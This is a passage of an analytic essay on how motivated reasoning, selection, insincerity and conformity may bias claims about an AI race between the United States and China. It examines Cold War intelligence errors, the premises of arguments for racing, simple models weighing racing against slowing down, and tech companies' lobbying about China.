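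Elections also help separate wishes from prior beliefs, because people often expect their own candidate to lose. Ben Tappin, who co-wrote the 2020 objection, had used this in an earlier experiment, *The Heart Trumps the Head* (Tappin, van der Leer and McKay, 2017). Before the 2016 US presidential election, 900 people said whom they wanted and whom they expected to win, and then saw evidence about the likely result. They changed their forecasts more when the evidence favoured the candidate they wanted, whether or not it agreed with what they had expected. In four studies with 4,010 participants, *Of preferences and priors* (Celniker and Ditto, 2024) compared people who knew the results of politically relevant research when they judged it with people who did not. Hutmacher and colleagues report that both wishes and prior beliefs biased these judgements.

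*Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?* (Little and Nunnari, 2025) reports the most useful of these experiments for a dispute among professional advocates. They rely on the fact that, under Bayes' rule, the order in which someone learns things should not affect what they end up believing. In the first study, people read reasons for or against a ballot proposition and also learned which party's politicians supported it. Endorsements by their own party swayed them a good deal, but the effect was no larger when the endorsements came before the reasons than after, so there was no sign that loyalty had changed how people read the reasons.

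In their second study, Little and Nunnari randomly assigned people to write an argument for or against a proposition. Among people who learned their side only after reading information about the proposition, those assigned to argue for it ended up about 7 points more favourable to it than those assigned to argue against it. The difference was about 12 points among people who knew their side before reading. Little and Nunnari speculate that politicians and activists may therefore be more prone to motivated reasoning than voters are. Unlike Thaler, they found no effect of partisanship, possibly because they chose propositions with support in both parties, while Thaler asked about subjects the parties fight over.

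So the objection weakens many older experiments but does not rule out the bias. It also does not explain where the starting beliefs came from. The analyst at 80 percent may have got there by spending ten years reading only what suited a policy, and responding correctly to new evidence would not make up for that. As Hutmacher and colleagues note, judging new evidence by old beliefs is sound only if people formed those beliefs soundly.

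### Who chooses to build

A group's opinions can lean one way because of who joined it, even if none of its members reasoned badly. Suppose 100 researchers have each thought carefully about the chance that advanced AI causes a catastrophe. Forty put it at 2 percent, thirty at 10 percent and thirty at 30 percent. If only the forty least worried are willing to build such systems, everyone at the AI companies will say 2 percent, while the other sixty researchers will average 20 percent. An observer would see a tenfold gap between people paid by AI companies and people who aren't, even though pay didn't change anyone's estimate.

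People who reject Anthropic's strategy of keeping a careful developer among the leaders are unlikely to apply for a job there, so agreement among its employees is weak evidence that the strategy is right. Organisations that campaign for a pause likewise attract people who already support one. In both cases, five hundred signatures from people who joined because they agreed are much weaker evidence than five hundred independent judgements.

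Even when nobody's judgment is biased, harm can result if the decision falls to whoever makes the most extreme estimate of the risk. Suppose ten companies could each release a dangerous system, and each has a 10 percent chance of honestly misjudging it as safe. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one releases it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. It works in reverse when any one of ten regulators can block a safe system, because the most worried regulator then decides for everybody.

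The best way to tell selection from motivated reasoning is to find out what people thought before they joined the company. If a researcher put the risk at 2 percent as a student and still does, the job didn't cause that estimate. If the estimate fell from 20 percent to 2 in the year after the researcher received shares, self-interest or self-persuasion becomes more plausible, though the researcher may have learned something at the company that outsiders don't know. Selection and motivated reasoning can also affect the same person, since someone who joins because they are not very worried will then spend years explaining why they aren't worried.

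### Saying what one does not believe

Lobbyists need not believe what they argue, and the tobacco industry left an unusually clear record of this. In 1963 Addison Yeaman, the top lawyer at the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson, wrote in an internal memo that nicotine is addictive and that the company was in the business of selling it. In 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies, including Brown & Williamson, told Congress under oath that they believed nicotine was not addictive.

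The company plainly said one thing in private and another in public, but it is harder to know what the men who testified believed. The hearing came three decades after the memo, and an executive who had spent his career defending cigarettes might have come to believe his own defense. Prosecutors looked into perjury and brought no charges. A company can therefore be insincere while its spokesman is merely biased, and the public hears the same statement whether he is biased or lying.

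*The partisan divide in factual beliefs is not just insincere political cheerleading* (Dolan, 2020) describes research in the *American Journal of Political Science* which found that ordinary voters' partisan disagreements over factual survey questions appear to be genuine. Some researchers had suspected that people who give partisan answers are only cheering for their side. The finding doesn't carry over easily to a company that lobbies on AI and China, because voters have no client and get nothing for their answers.

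A sincere but biased person acts on their belief and can lose money by doing so, while an insincere advocate bases private plans on a different view. If a company told Congress that China was about to overtake it but told its investors that its lead was safe, the investors would probably have heard its real opinion. A good enough argument may change a biased person's mind, but a paid advocate who privately accepts the argument will keep repeating the same position until the client's interests change.

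### Going along with the room

People also misstate their views because they fear what colleagues will think. In *Under Pressure*, Cerny and Truex (2024) looked for this among Americans who work on foreign policy. They started from a complaint, made by the journalist Fareed Zakaria among others, that Washington's view of China had become groupthink.

In 2023 researchers emailed 7,841 people at 102 think tanks and similar organisations, and 495 responded, a rate of 6.3 percent. The researchers asked roughly half of the respondents to type in their names, which only the researchers would see, before answering questions about China. They promised the rest anonymity. If people privately disliked the hard line on China but were afraid to say so, those who gave their names should have sounded more hawkish than those who were anonymous.

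Overall, those who gave their names were somewhat more inclined to call China an enemy, but the difference could be due to chance. Cerny and Truex had also predicted that junior people would conform more than senior ones, but the survey results didn't support this. Instead, senior people felt colder toward China when they gave their names, by about 5 points on a 100-point scale.

The survey ended by asking whether respondents or their colleagues had ever experienced social pressure to express certain views on China policy. Of the 495 respondents, 21.8 percent said yes, 71.3 percent said no, and the rest declined to answer. Giving a name was associated with consistently more hawkish answers only among those who said yes, by about a quarter to half a point on a five-point scale. In that group, respondents who gave their names were more likely to say, for example, that China needed to be contained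 quickly and that the US military should defend Taiwan.

That result deserves less confidence than the overall one. Cerny and Truex did not plan the comparison in advance, and it rests on about 108 people divided between two groups. The question about pressure also came after the request for a name, so the request may have influenced who reported pressure. More people abandoned the survey when it asked for their names, a difference of about 10 percent of the sample, and those who left tended to be friendlier to China. Cerny and Truex argue that this would make the measured effect too small, which is possible if the people who left had the most to hide. But it could also create a false effect, because a group that loses people friendlier to China will sound more hawkish even if nobody changes an answer.

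The abstract slightly overstates the data when it says that roughly a quarter of respondents noted pressure to be more hawkish. The question covered pressure in any direction, on colleagues as well as the respondent. Of the 75 people who described an example, 60 described pressure to be more hawkish or more critical of China. About 34 percent of the least hawkish quarter of the sample reported pressure, compared with 16 percent of the most hawkish quarter.

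Cerny and Truex also interviewed 55 people, most of them specialists on East Asia. A few described a boss who censored them, but most said they could speak their minds. The most common response to the pressure was what Cerny and Truex call discourse mirroring, in which an adviser agrees that China is a threat before making a moderate recommendation. One interviewee compared it to marriage, where you repeat your spouse's complaint before you disagree with it. Another thought that colleagues who were a five out of ten on hawkishness presented themselves as a seven.

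One interviewee described outright exaggeration by people in Washington who wanted Congress to rebuild the country's military industry. They had said that "it's inconvenient to say that there's not going to be war in 2027". Someone who talks like this has started with the policy and chosen a threat large enough to justify it. An outsider can't tell whether they also believe in the threat.

When these professionals answered anonymously, about 34 percent agreed that the United States must act fast to contain China and 43 percent disagreed, after weighting to correct for the small number of Republicans. Cerny and Truex suspect that people in the field think their colleagues are more hawkish than they really are, but admit that this is hard to prove.

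This evidence doesn't show whether Washington exaggerates the threat from China, because people can feel pressure to say things that are true. Cerny and Truex disclose that they are both Democrats associated with less confrontational views on China, which may have affected who agreed to talk to them. Some of their interviewees thought the government still underestimated China, and some recalled that hawks had been the outcasts in the years of free trade. The survey covered China policy in general, and AI could be different. The mood may also have changed since 2023. The political scientist Daniel Drezner wrote in 2026 that Trump had become noticeably reluctant to criticise China.

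In The National Interest's *Washington is Suffering from Policy Capture, Not Groupthink, on China*, the sociologist David McCourt instead attributes the hard line to opponents of the old policy of engagement, who set out to win the positions that decide policy and succeeded under Trump and then Biden. Groupthink in its original sense happens in small groups that want to preserve harmony, whereas experts on China argue constantly. The variety of opinion that Cerny and Truex found fits his account quite well. If he is right, appointing a devil's advocate would achieve little, because the people in charge have already heard the objections and rejected them. McCourt accepts that American policy would have hardened anyway as China grew stronger and more repressive.

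### What a motive proves

In an essay of the 1940s, C. S. Lewis invented a character named Ezekiel Bulver, who decides at the age of five that he never needs to refute an argument. He can assume that his opponent is wrong and explain how they came to be so silly. This method works equally well against anyone, so it can't show who is right. Nvidia has an interest in selling chips, and campaigners for a pause have staked their reputations on AI being dangerous, but neither fact shows whether people will lose control of advanced AI. That depends on how the systems work and what people do with them.

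A speaker's motives matter when readers have to take the speaker's word for a claim, but not when they can check the argument's premises themselves. The weight of a speaker's testimony is a likelihood ratio, the probability that the speaker would make the claim if it were true divided by the probability that they would make it if it were false.

In an example with invented numbers, a chip exporter has a 95 percent chance of saying that export controls are failing if they are, and a 90 percent chance of saying so if they are working. The likelihood ratio is 1.06, so the statement should barely change anyone's mind. A disinterested engineer might have an 80 percent chance of saying it if it were true and a 20 percent chance if it were false, which gives a ratio of 4. Discounting the exporter's statement returns listeners to the view they held before. People who expose a motive often forget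 that this gives no reason to believe the opposite.

When the same exporter admits that the controls are working, the listener should give the statement more weight. On these numbers, the exporter would say so 10 percent of the time if the controls were working and 5 percent of the time if they were not, a ratio of 2. This is why courts and historians give weight to statements against a speaker's interest. But the listener should also work out what the speaker's interest is, since a company might gain from seeming to confess that its product is dangerously powerful.

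Readers can also fairly discount an argument when the person making it has chosen which facts to present. A lobbyist's brief can mislead even if every sentence in it is true, because the reader doesn't see what the lobbyist left out. This matters a great deal in AI strategy, where much of the evidence is in classified files or in tests that companies run on their own models.

### The missile gap and the Soviet bomb

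Two American estimates from the Cold War are useful here because the facts later became known. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in October 1957, American officials needed to know how many intercontinental missiles the Soviets would build. The intelligence agencies wrote joint estimates that recorded their disagreements. In August 1960, the Air Force expected the Soviets to have about 200 launchers by mid-1961, the CIA expected about 150, and the Army and Navy expected about 50. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president that year on the claim that there was a "missile gap" and America was falling behind.

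The order of these figures matches the interests of the armed services. The Air Force was buying bombers and missiles, and a large Soviet force was the best argument for buying more. The Army and the Navy were competing with it for money. By September 1961, photographs from the new Corona spy satellites had brought the joint estimate down to between 10 and 25 launchers. The Air Force dissented and estimated about 50, when the real number was about four.

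Motivated reasoning alone is too simple an explanation for the Air Force's overestimates of the Soviet missile force. Officers who thought long-range missiles would decide the next war were more likely to have joined the Air Force in the first place. Some officers may have knowingly exaggerated to protect a budget, and others may have thought it their duty to plan for the worst. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev also deliberately misled everybody by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. The first Soviet long-range missile was so cumbersome that his government built only a handful and waited for a better design, but Americans had little way of knowing about that decision.

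The Army and Navy's estimate was the closest to the truth, even though their budget motive was as obvious as the Air Force's. Anyone who had dismissed it as budget politics would have rejected the best estimate available.

A decade earlier, US intelligence made the opposite error. In July 1948 the director of the CIA told President Truman that the earliest the Soviets could have an atomic bomb was mid-1950, and that the most probable date was mid-1953. They tested one on 29 August 1949, and an American plane picked up the fallout five days later. A CIA memo of 20 September still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date, evidently because its writers had not heard about the test. Truman announced it to the public three days later.

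General Leslie Groves, who ran the American bomb project during the war, thought the Soviets might need as long as twenty years to build a bomb. He believed that the United States and Britain had secured most of the world's good uranium ore, and he had a low opinion of Soviet industry. He also had reasons to want a long monopoly, because he was proud of the project and defended a policy of secrecy that made most sense if the secret would last. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two of the scientists who oversaw the project, warned in 1944 that another capable country could catch up in three or four years. Their estimate was about right, but they also had a reason to prefer it, because they favoured international control of atomic weapons and a short monopoly strengthened their case.

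Ignorance could explain much of the American failure to predict the Soviet atomic test of 1949. Analysts did not know that the physicist Klaus Fuchs had passed the design of the bomb to Moscow, and they underestimated how much uranium the Soviets could get from eastern Germany and elsewhere. Still, people who relied on the American nuclear monopoly had little incentive to ask what would happen if their assumption about uranium was wrong. Motivated reasoning can lead people to underestimate a rival's progress as easily as to overestimate it.

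### Signs that an outsider can look for

The agencies of 1960 had different interests and estimated the same quantity, so their figures could be compared with what each wanted to buy. The same comparison is worth making in AI. If chipmakers, AI companies and campaigners for a pause all estimate how far China is behind, and their figures fall in the order their interests would predict, at least some of them are probably responding to something besides the evidence, although selection could produce the same order.

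Repeated errors in the same direction are stronger evidence of motivated reasoning than a single error. The US Air Force overestimated Soviet long-range bombers in the mid-1950s, and later overestimated Soviet missiles. Honest forecasters also make mistakes, but over many forecasts their errors should be inconvenient for them about as often as convenient.

Treating every possible observation as support for a claim is also suspicious. When American spy planes found few launch sites, believers in the missile gap could reply that the rest lay in areas the planes had not photographed. That was reasonable for a while, since the planes had covered only part of the country. But by the laws of probability, a person's present confidence in a claim must equal the average of what it would be after each possible observation, weighted by how probable each one is. If finding missiles would have raised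 believers' confidence in the gap, then searching and finding none had to lower it, at least slightly. Similarly, someone who would take a strong new Chinese model as proof of a race can't also take a weak one as proof that China is hiding its best work, unless they expected that in advance.

Another possible sign of motivated reasoning is that a person's answers to largely separate questions all support the policy they favour. These questions might include whether China is racing, whether it would keep an agreement and whether engineers can make powerful AI safe. The agreement may be a coincidence, or the person may have chosen the policy because of those answers. But someone who has followed the evidence can usually name a fact they wish were not true.

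How people respond to strong evidence is also a clue to whether their reasoning is motivated. Once the satellite photographs arrived, the Air Force cut its figure for mid-1961 from about 200 launchers to about 50. This looks much like the limit Kunda described, where people hold on to as much of a conclusion as they can still defend. But a paid advocate or a frightened junior analyst might have done the same, so even this response can't show what someone privately believed.

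None of these signs would have exposed the CIA's error in 1960 either. The agency had no missiles to buy, and its estimate of Soviet missiles was lower than the Air Force's but still nearly forty times too high.

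## The arguments for and against racing, premise by premise

The case for racing China to AGI rests on at least six separate claims, whereas the missile gap dispute was about one number. Someone who already favours a policy can slant any of those claims.

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on AI safety at OpenAI until the company fired him in April 2024. That June, he argued for racing in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. His argument has roughly the following premises.

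1. China's government will seek AGI.
2. Whoever reaches superintelligence first gains a decisive strategic advantage.
3. If the United States slows down, it forfeits its lead.
4. A Chinese victory would be far worse than an American one.
5. No agreement to hold back would last, because either side could cheat in secret.
6. The United States can move fast and still keep control of its systems.

Aschenbrenner holds the last premise in a weaker form than many advocates of racing do. He expects extreme safety risks and thinks the United States might have to stop for six months at a critical moment. He argues that only a country with a long lead could do this. The United States could use part of a two-year lead to work on safety, but it would have to move as fast as possible if it were only two months ahead.

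Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, agree with much of this view but reach the opposite conclusion. They see three dangers in a race. The United States could lose it. The race could also start a war, since AI would shorten the time for nuclear decisions, and a government that expects its rival to gain permanent dominance may prefer to strike first. Finally, people could lose control of the AI, in which case neither country wins. They want Washington to work on safety, alone and with others, and to avoid provoking China into a race that they think it has not yet entered.

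The first danger they raise, the chance of losing, is an odd argument against racing because it is also a reason to race faster. It supports their case only if American haste is what would make China race. The danger of war is better founded, although they give reasons to doubt it themselves: both countries have nuclear weapons, and leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until quite late.

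### What China wants and what the winner gets

Aschenbrenner's first premise, in 2024, was a forecast about China, not a claim that it was already racing. He wrote about what would happen "if and when the CCP [Chinese Communist Party] wakes up to AGI" and advised Americans to plan for an all-out Chinese effort. He allowed that the Party might instead see AI as a threat to its rule and stifle it. Evidence about China's present aims can therefore test his premise only in part.

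American AI companies, the armed services and the officials who wrote the export controls all gain if people believe China is racing, while people who want a truce gain if the public doubts it. Nvidia could gain or lose, because fear of China speeds up building in the US but also makes a ban on selling chips to China more likely.

Aschenbrenner supports the second premise with the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, and the American-led coalition barely matched it in troops and tanks. But the coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead in technology. It won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 31 tanks while destroying more than 3,000. If superintelligent researchers compress a century of military progress into a decade, he reasons, a lead of a year or two could be just as decisive. He thinks the leading side could even defeat nuclear weapons, with sensors that find submarines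 and swarms of tiny drones that disable missiles.

Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and the coalition's advantage came from equipment it had already built and deployed, so the war is weak evidence of how quickly a lead in AI would become a lead in weapons. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even from superintelligence. They also cite others who expect spies to erase any lead.

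People on opposite sides have a motive to exaggerate this premise. Lawfare reported that Aschenbrenner was raising millions of dollars for an investment fund built on his thesis, and the fund later grew to over $1.5 billion, according to an Aalborg University course reading list. Pause campaigners' case also depends on AI being immensely powerful, because otherwise losing control of it would not be a catastrophe. Those who call AI a normal technology have a motive to understate the premise.

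In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt that the first country to build AGI could dominate the rest, yet they list a takeover by misaligned AGI among the main dangers. A system able to overpower humanity should be able to overpower one rival government on its owner's behalf. They could reply that theft and competition would give several countries similar systems, so no owner would dominate, while a misaligned system would be dangerous whoever owned it. That reply is fair, but it is still worth noticing when someone rates AI's power high in one part of an argument and low in another.

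### Leads, dictators and treaties

Aschenbrenner thought China could catch up by building more computing capacity and stealing American algorithms. Chinese-made chips gave perhaps a half to a third of the performance per dollar of Nvidia's, which he considered good enough. China had also added about as much electricity capacity in a decade as the United States has in total. America's real advantage was in algorithms, but he believed the labs guarded them so badly that China could take them.

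If he was right about theft, speed does little to protect the lead, because faster American progress gives the thieves better things to steal. Guarding the labs would help more, and he urgently calls for that too. Politicians tend to use the premise to argue against regulation instead. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a critical account of the race narrative, quotes Senator Ted Cruz saying that America should outrace China in innovation, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". Companies that would have to obey the regulations have a motive to agree. Advocates of a slowdown are tempted to assume that the lead is long enough to allow one, or that China would slow down too.

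On the fourth premise, Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence could make a dictatorship permanent, because robot soldiers and police would never mutiny and AI could watch every citizen for signs of dissent. He points to the Chinese Communist Party's detention of a million Uyghurs and its suppression of Hong Kong. These are strong grounds for fearing the Party's rule, but he admits that he does not know what it intends abroad and that it might leave other countries alone. Rendall and colleagues object that an American monopoly on superintelligence could also empower a dictator at home.

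Financial interests can shape judgements about how bad it would be for China to lead in AI. Anthropic wrote in 2026 that democracies "must lead in AI development and deployment". Its staff may well believe this, but the position also suits an American AI company. Moral conviction is probably the stronger influence. People appalled by China's internment camps may find it hard to say that a world led by the Communist Party would still be much better than extinction, while people who fear extinction may prefer not to dwell on the camps.

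Aschenbrenner calls the hope of a safety treaty "fanciful". He notes that the Americans and the Soviets cut their nuclear arsenals in the 1980s but kept thousands of warheads each, so neither could gain much by cheating. He argues that a treaty is much less stable when the technology is changing fast and a few months of secret work could put a cheater permanently ahead. He wants the US to win first and then offer China a deal, in which the US would share the benefits and promise not to interfere in China's affairs if China accepted safety rules. Rendall and colleagues reply that this plan assumes China would neither attack while it was losing nor resist afterwards, and that Washington would still care about safety once it was ahead.

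The case against treaties depends heavily on the second premise. The larger the prize for cheating, the less likely an agreement is to hold, so anyone who overrates the prize will underrate diplomacy. People who want a pause are tempted to overrate diplomacy, since their policy needs inspections to work. Rendall and colleagues do concede that better algorithms would eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware, which would make a permanent ban very hard to enforce.

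AI companies take a third position, that they would slow down if everyone did. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes Anthropic's view that a meaningful slowdown needs leading labs in several countries to agree. The Center for American Progress noted that OpenAI's chief scientist had endorsed a coordinated slowdown, while OpenAI itself had announced no formal pause. Such an offer is easy to make when nobody expects the other side to meet its condition. The condition may also be right, because a lab that stops alone may achieve very little.

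### Keeping control at speed

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject racing, but they give the strongest version of the sixth premise. In this version, researchers learn most about controlling powerful AI by studying powerful AI, and such systems can do some of the research. Slowing AI development would therefore also slow safety research.

The economist Li Gan assumes nearly the reverse in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026). In Gan's model, safety knowledge builds up month by month and makes every later system less dangerous. Three competing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates programming to AI that beats top experts in every field, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under a common speed limit they take 69 months, and the chance falls to about 4 percent. When only one lab holds back, the industry gets much less of the benefit.

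Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from another group's scenario and does not offer them as estimates. The fall to 4 percent also depends on safety research producing as much per month with weak models as with strong ones. That is the point in dispute, and a reader who likes or dislikes the result should check it first. Companies and their investors gain when people are confident that control will keep up, while safety researchers and campaigners gain when people worry that it won't.

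### How small shifts change the answer

The earlier calculation about a pause left China out. To bring it in, suppose an American policymaker values losing control of AI at 0, American success at 1, and Chinese success at some figure *v* in between. Let *p* be the chance of losing control, whoever wins, and *q* the chance that China wins. The value of a policy is then

(1 − *p*) × (1 − *q* + *qv*).

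The first bracket is the chance that people keep control. The second is how good the result is on average if they do.

In a purely illustrative case, racing carries a 20 percent chance of losing control and a 20 percent chance that China wins. Slowing down lowers the chance of losing control to 10 percent but raises the chance that China wins to 50 percent. With *v* at 0.5, racing is worth 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 and slowing down is worth 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675, so the policymaker should race.

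Racing and a slowdown tie at 0.675 if the risk of losing control under racing is raised from 20 to 25 percent. They also tie, at 0.72, if China's chance of winning under a slowdown is lowered from 50 to 40 percent. Smaller changes combined can also produce a tie if they all favor the same option.

| | Leaning toward racing | Starting estimates | Leaning toward slowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| *p* if America races | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
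| *q* if America slows | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| *v* | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Value of racing | 0.728 | 0.720 | 0.711 |
| Value of slowing | 0.633 | 0.675 | 0.714 |

In the right-hand column, shifts of two, three and six points together reverse the conclusion, though none would alone. Equal shifts in the other direction double racing's margin. An analyst could defend every figure in the table, and none would look biased on its own.

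Two people could agree on every probability and still disagree about racing, because *v* depends on how much worse than defeat they think extinction is. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, use a similar model but count the harm from uncontrolled superintelligence separately, and that harm can be many times the benefit of winning. If winning is worth 1, losing safely 0 and catastrophe −1, then *v* on the scale above is 0.5. If catastrophe is worth −9, *v* is 0.9, and slowing scores 0.855 to racing's 0.784. With the starting estimates for everything else, slowing scores higher than racing once *v* passes about 0.66.

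The calculation leaves out war, and an extra 6.25 percent chance of a ruinous war under racing would be enough to produce a tie. It also leaves out the benefits of getting useful AI sooner, an omission that favours slowing. It assumes that if people keep control, one country or the other must dominate. Most importantly, it assumes that China does not react, though an American slowdown might lead China to slow down too, or to speed up.

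Roussel and colleagues let both countries choose whether to race or pause. Both pause if they fear catastrophe enough, and both race if they fear it too little, most readily when neither is ahead. At intermediate levels of fear, either each country would pause if it trusted the other to, or the leader pauses while the country behind races. Their assumptions favour a moratorium, since they give racing a 15 percent chance of catastrophe and assume a pause carries no risk. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2025 statement against superintelligence. Dung co-wrote this paper and both papers against racing, so the three are not independent assessments.

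Other models predict a race because they leave out catastrophe. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defines a country's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. The formula omits loss of control, so any delay for safety counts as a pure loss, and both countries cut safety to the minimum. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present the usual version of the race as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Each side gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race, while a lone racer gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. But if a lone racer might lose control of its AI, its payoff could easily fall below 3, and each side would then do better to hold back if its rival does.

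### Racing to the precipice

Much of this modelling descends from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team receives a random skill level between 0 and μ, then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of skill minus safety wins. Its AI works properly with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

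A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team succeeds, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The payoff 1 − *e* corresponds to *v* in the calculation above.

Suppose first that no team knows how skilled any team is, including itself. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ, and winning instead of losing to an equally careful rival is worth *s* × *e*. But the cut also adds a little danger to the wins the team would have had anyway, which are 1/*n* of the total with *n* teams. The gain and the loss balance at a safety level of *s* = μ/(*en*), so the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(*en*), or zero once μ is at least *en*.

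More enmity and more teams increase the danger, while a larger μ reduces it, because skipping precautions gains a team little when skill decides the race. With μ at 1.5 and full enmity, the risk of disaster is 25 percent with two teams and 70 percent with five.

Knowledge about skill changes the result, as the formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derive show for two teams with μ at 1.5.

| What the teams know | Risk at *e* = 1 | Risk at *e* = 0.5 |
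|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill, not even their own | 25% | 0% |
| Only their own skill | 50% | 33% |
| Everyone's skill | 52% | 30% |

A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and so does a strong team that can see a rival close behind. Complete ignorance is always safest in this model. But at lower enmity, open information can be slightly safer than private information (right-hand column). Adding teams can also reduce the risk if each knows only its own skill and skill matters a lot. With μ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3 percent to about 1.3 percent, because only weak teams gamble and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals.

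Exaggerating how bad a rival's victory would be is therefore riskier than it looks. In the worked example, a lower *v* only made racing more attractive. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, every team that believes the exaggeration also becomes less careful, which raises the chance of disaster for everybody.

The finding about information may not carry over to real companies, which can watch each other and respond. Armstrong and colleagues (2013) had each team choose its level of safety only once, so no team could respond to a rival's move. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up or stop at any moment, while knowledge of how to keep AI safe advances steadily. A disaster would end both firms' profits. The firms always race when the risk is low and restrain themselves without any government when it is high, and at intermediate risk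 either pattern can last. If firms can hide their progress for a while, restraint becomes harder to sustain, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival notices. A company that wants secrecy can therefore accurately cite the 2013 result, while a campaigner for openness can accurately cite the 2026 one.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides a little experimental evidence. In a short, stylised race, participants' safety choices depended on their position and their opponent's actions. The researchers had not planned those analyses in advance, and the participants risked only their own payoffs, whereas a real disaster would affect everyone.

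### "China", "the US" and the word "race"

Some writers never argue for a premise because their wording already assumes it. Newsletters on AI policy say, for example, that China has tried to keep its access to chips by smuggling them, buying versions just under the legal limit, and building up its own industry. That describes one actor with one plan. Yet smugglers brought in the banned chips, private companies bought what the law allowed, and ministries subsidised factories. Some of them may have been working together, but the newsletters' wording gives no evidence of it, and a reader who accepts the description has already accepted part of the claim that China is racing.

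The term "the US" has the same problem. Google and Microsoft probably worry more about each other's chip supply than about that of the Chinese technology company Alibaba. Both are also separate from the American government, which for years largely let companies direct AI research.

Defenders of the shorthand can fairly answer that governments do shape this industry. The American military and space programmes bought many of the earliest chips. Taiwan's government invited the engineer Morris Chang to found TSMC, now the leading maker of advanced chips, and provided about half of its starting money. Governments still shape the industry through export controls and subsidies. An "American lead" also means something even if no official planned it, because companies based in the United States pay its taxes, obey its laws and would be within its government's reach in a war.

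Using "China" as shorthand is mostly harmless when describing where the chips and companies are, but it misleads when it attributes an intention. "China is behind in chips" means much the same if "Chinese companies" replaces "China", but a claim that "China wants AGI first" should specify who wants it, such as Xi Jinping, the planning ministry or the founder of DeepSeek. Aschenbrenner does name the Party, but his phrase about its waking up to AGI suggests that it will want to race as soon as it pays attention, when it might decide to regulate instead.

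*US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports Chinese experts' view that Amodei and his American opponents both want to contain China. This view has some basis, since Amodei does want to keep the American lead, but it turns a real disagreement into a single national plot. The article also reports House Speaker Mike Johnson's remark that there could be no moratorium without losing the edge to China. Amodei had asked companies only to slow down, which is a smaller request and harder to dismiss.

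The word "race" implies a finishing line. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that nobody speaks of a race for GDP, because no level of GDP ends the contest. Anyone who calls the competition over AI a race has therefore partly granted the second premise, that someone can win it for good. Mathematical models can build in similar assumptions. Roussel and colleagues' model and the worked example both treat each country as a single player, so neither can represent one American company slowing down while another speeds up. Gan's model has companies as players, which suits the dispute within the American industry better but leaves out the Chinese government.

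## Claims about China's aims made by those who want the United States ahead

American technology companies have warned officials about Chinese AI for nearly a decade, usually while asking the government for something. *When the Chips are Down* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, Liu, Snell and Hashim, 2026) traces this history and describes how companies have used the race with China to argue for export controls, military contracts and lighter regulation. Liu retells much of it in Transformer.

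### What the companies asked for

In 2017 China's cabinet, the State Council, published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. The same year, according to the New Yorker, Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said that his company would need billions in federal money to compete. Kanchwala (2026), in *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government*, reports that intelligence agencies found no evidence of such a project, and one official concluded that Altman's warning was a sales pitch.

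The official may have been right, but nobody outside the room can tell what Altman believed. Someone who already thought AGI was the most important technology in history might have seen an AGI programme in the 2030 plan. Either way, Altman was asking for public money based on a claim that the agencies could not confirm.

A year later, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, warned senators that America would fall behind Chinese competitors if it restricted work on technologies such as facial recognition. They had summoned him over the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained data on millions of Facebook users. Two years before the hearing, he had gone jogging around Tiananmen Square while trying to win over the Chinese government. His public view of China changed as his company's interests did, though he may also have learned something about the Chinese government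 when it turned him away.

Military suppliers had more direct reasons to talk about China. Alexandr Wang ran Scale AI, which won a $249 million deal with the Defense Department in 2022. He told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI. If he meant all spending, later figures suggest the opposite. Kyle Chan, a fellow at Brookings, told a House committee in April 2026 that Alibaba planned to invest $53 billion in AI over three years. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone.

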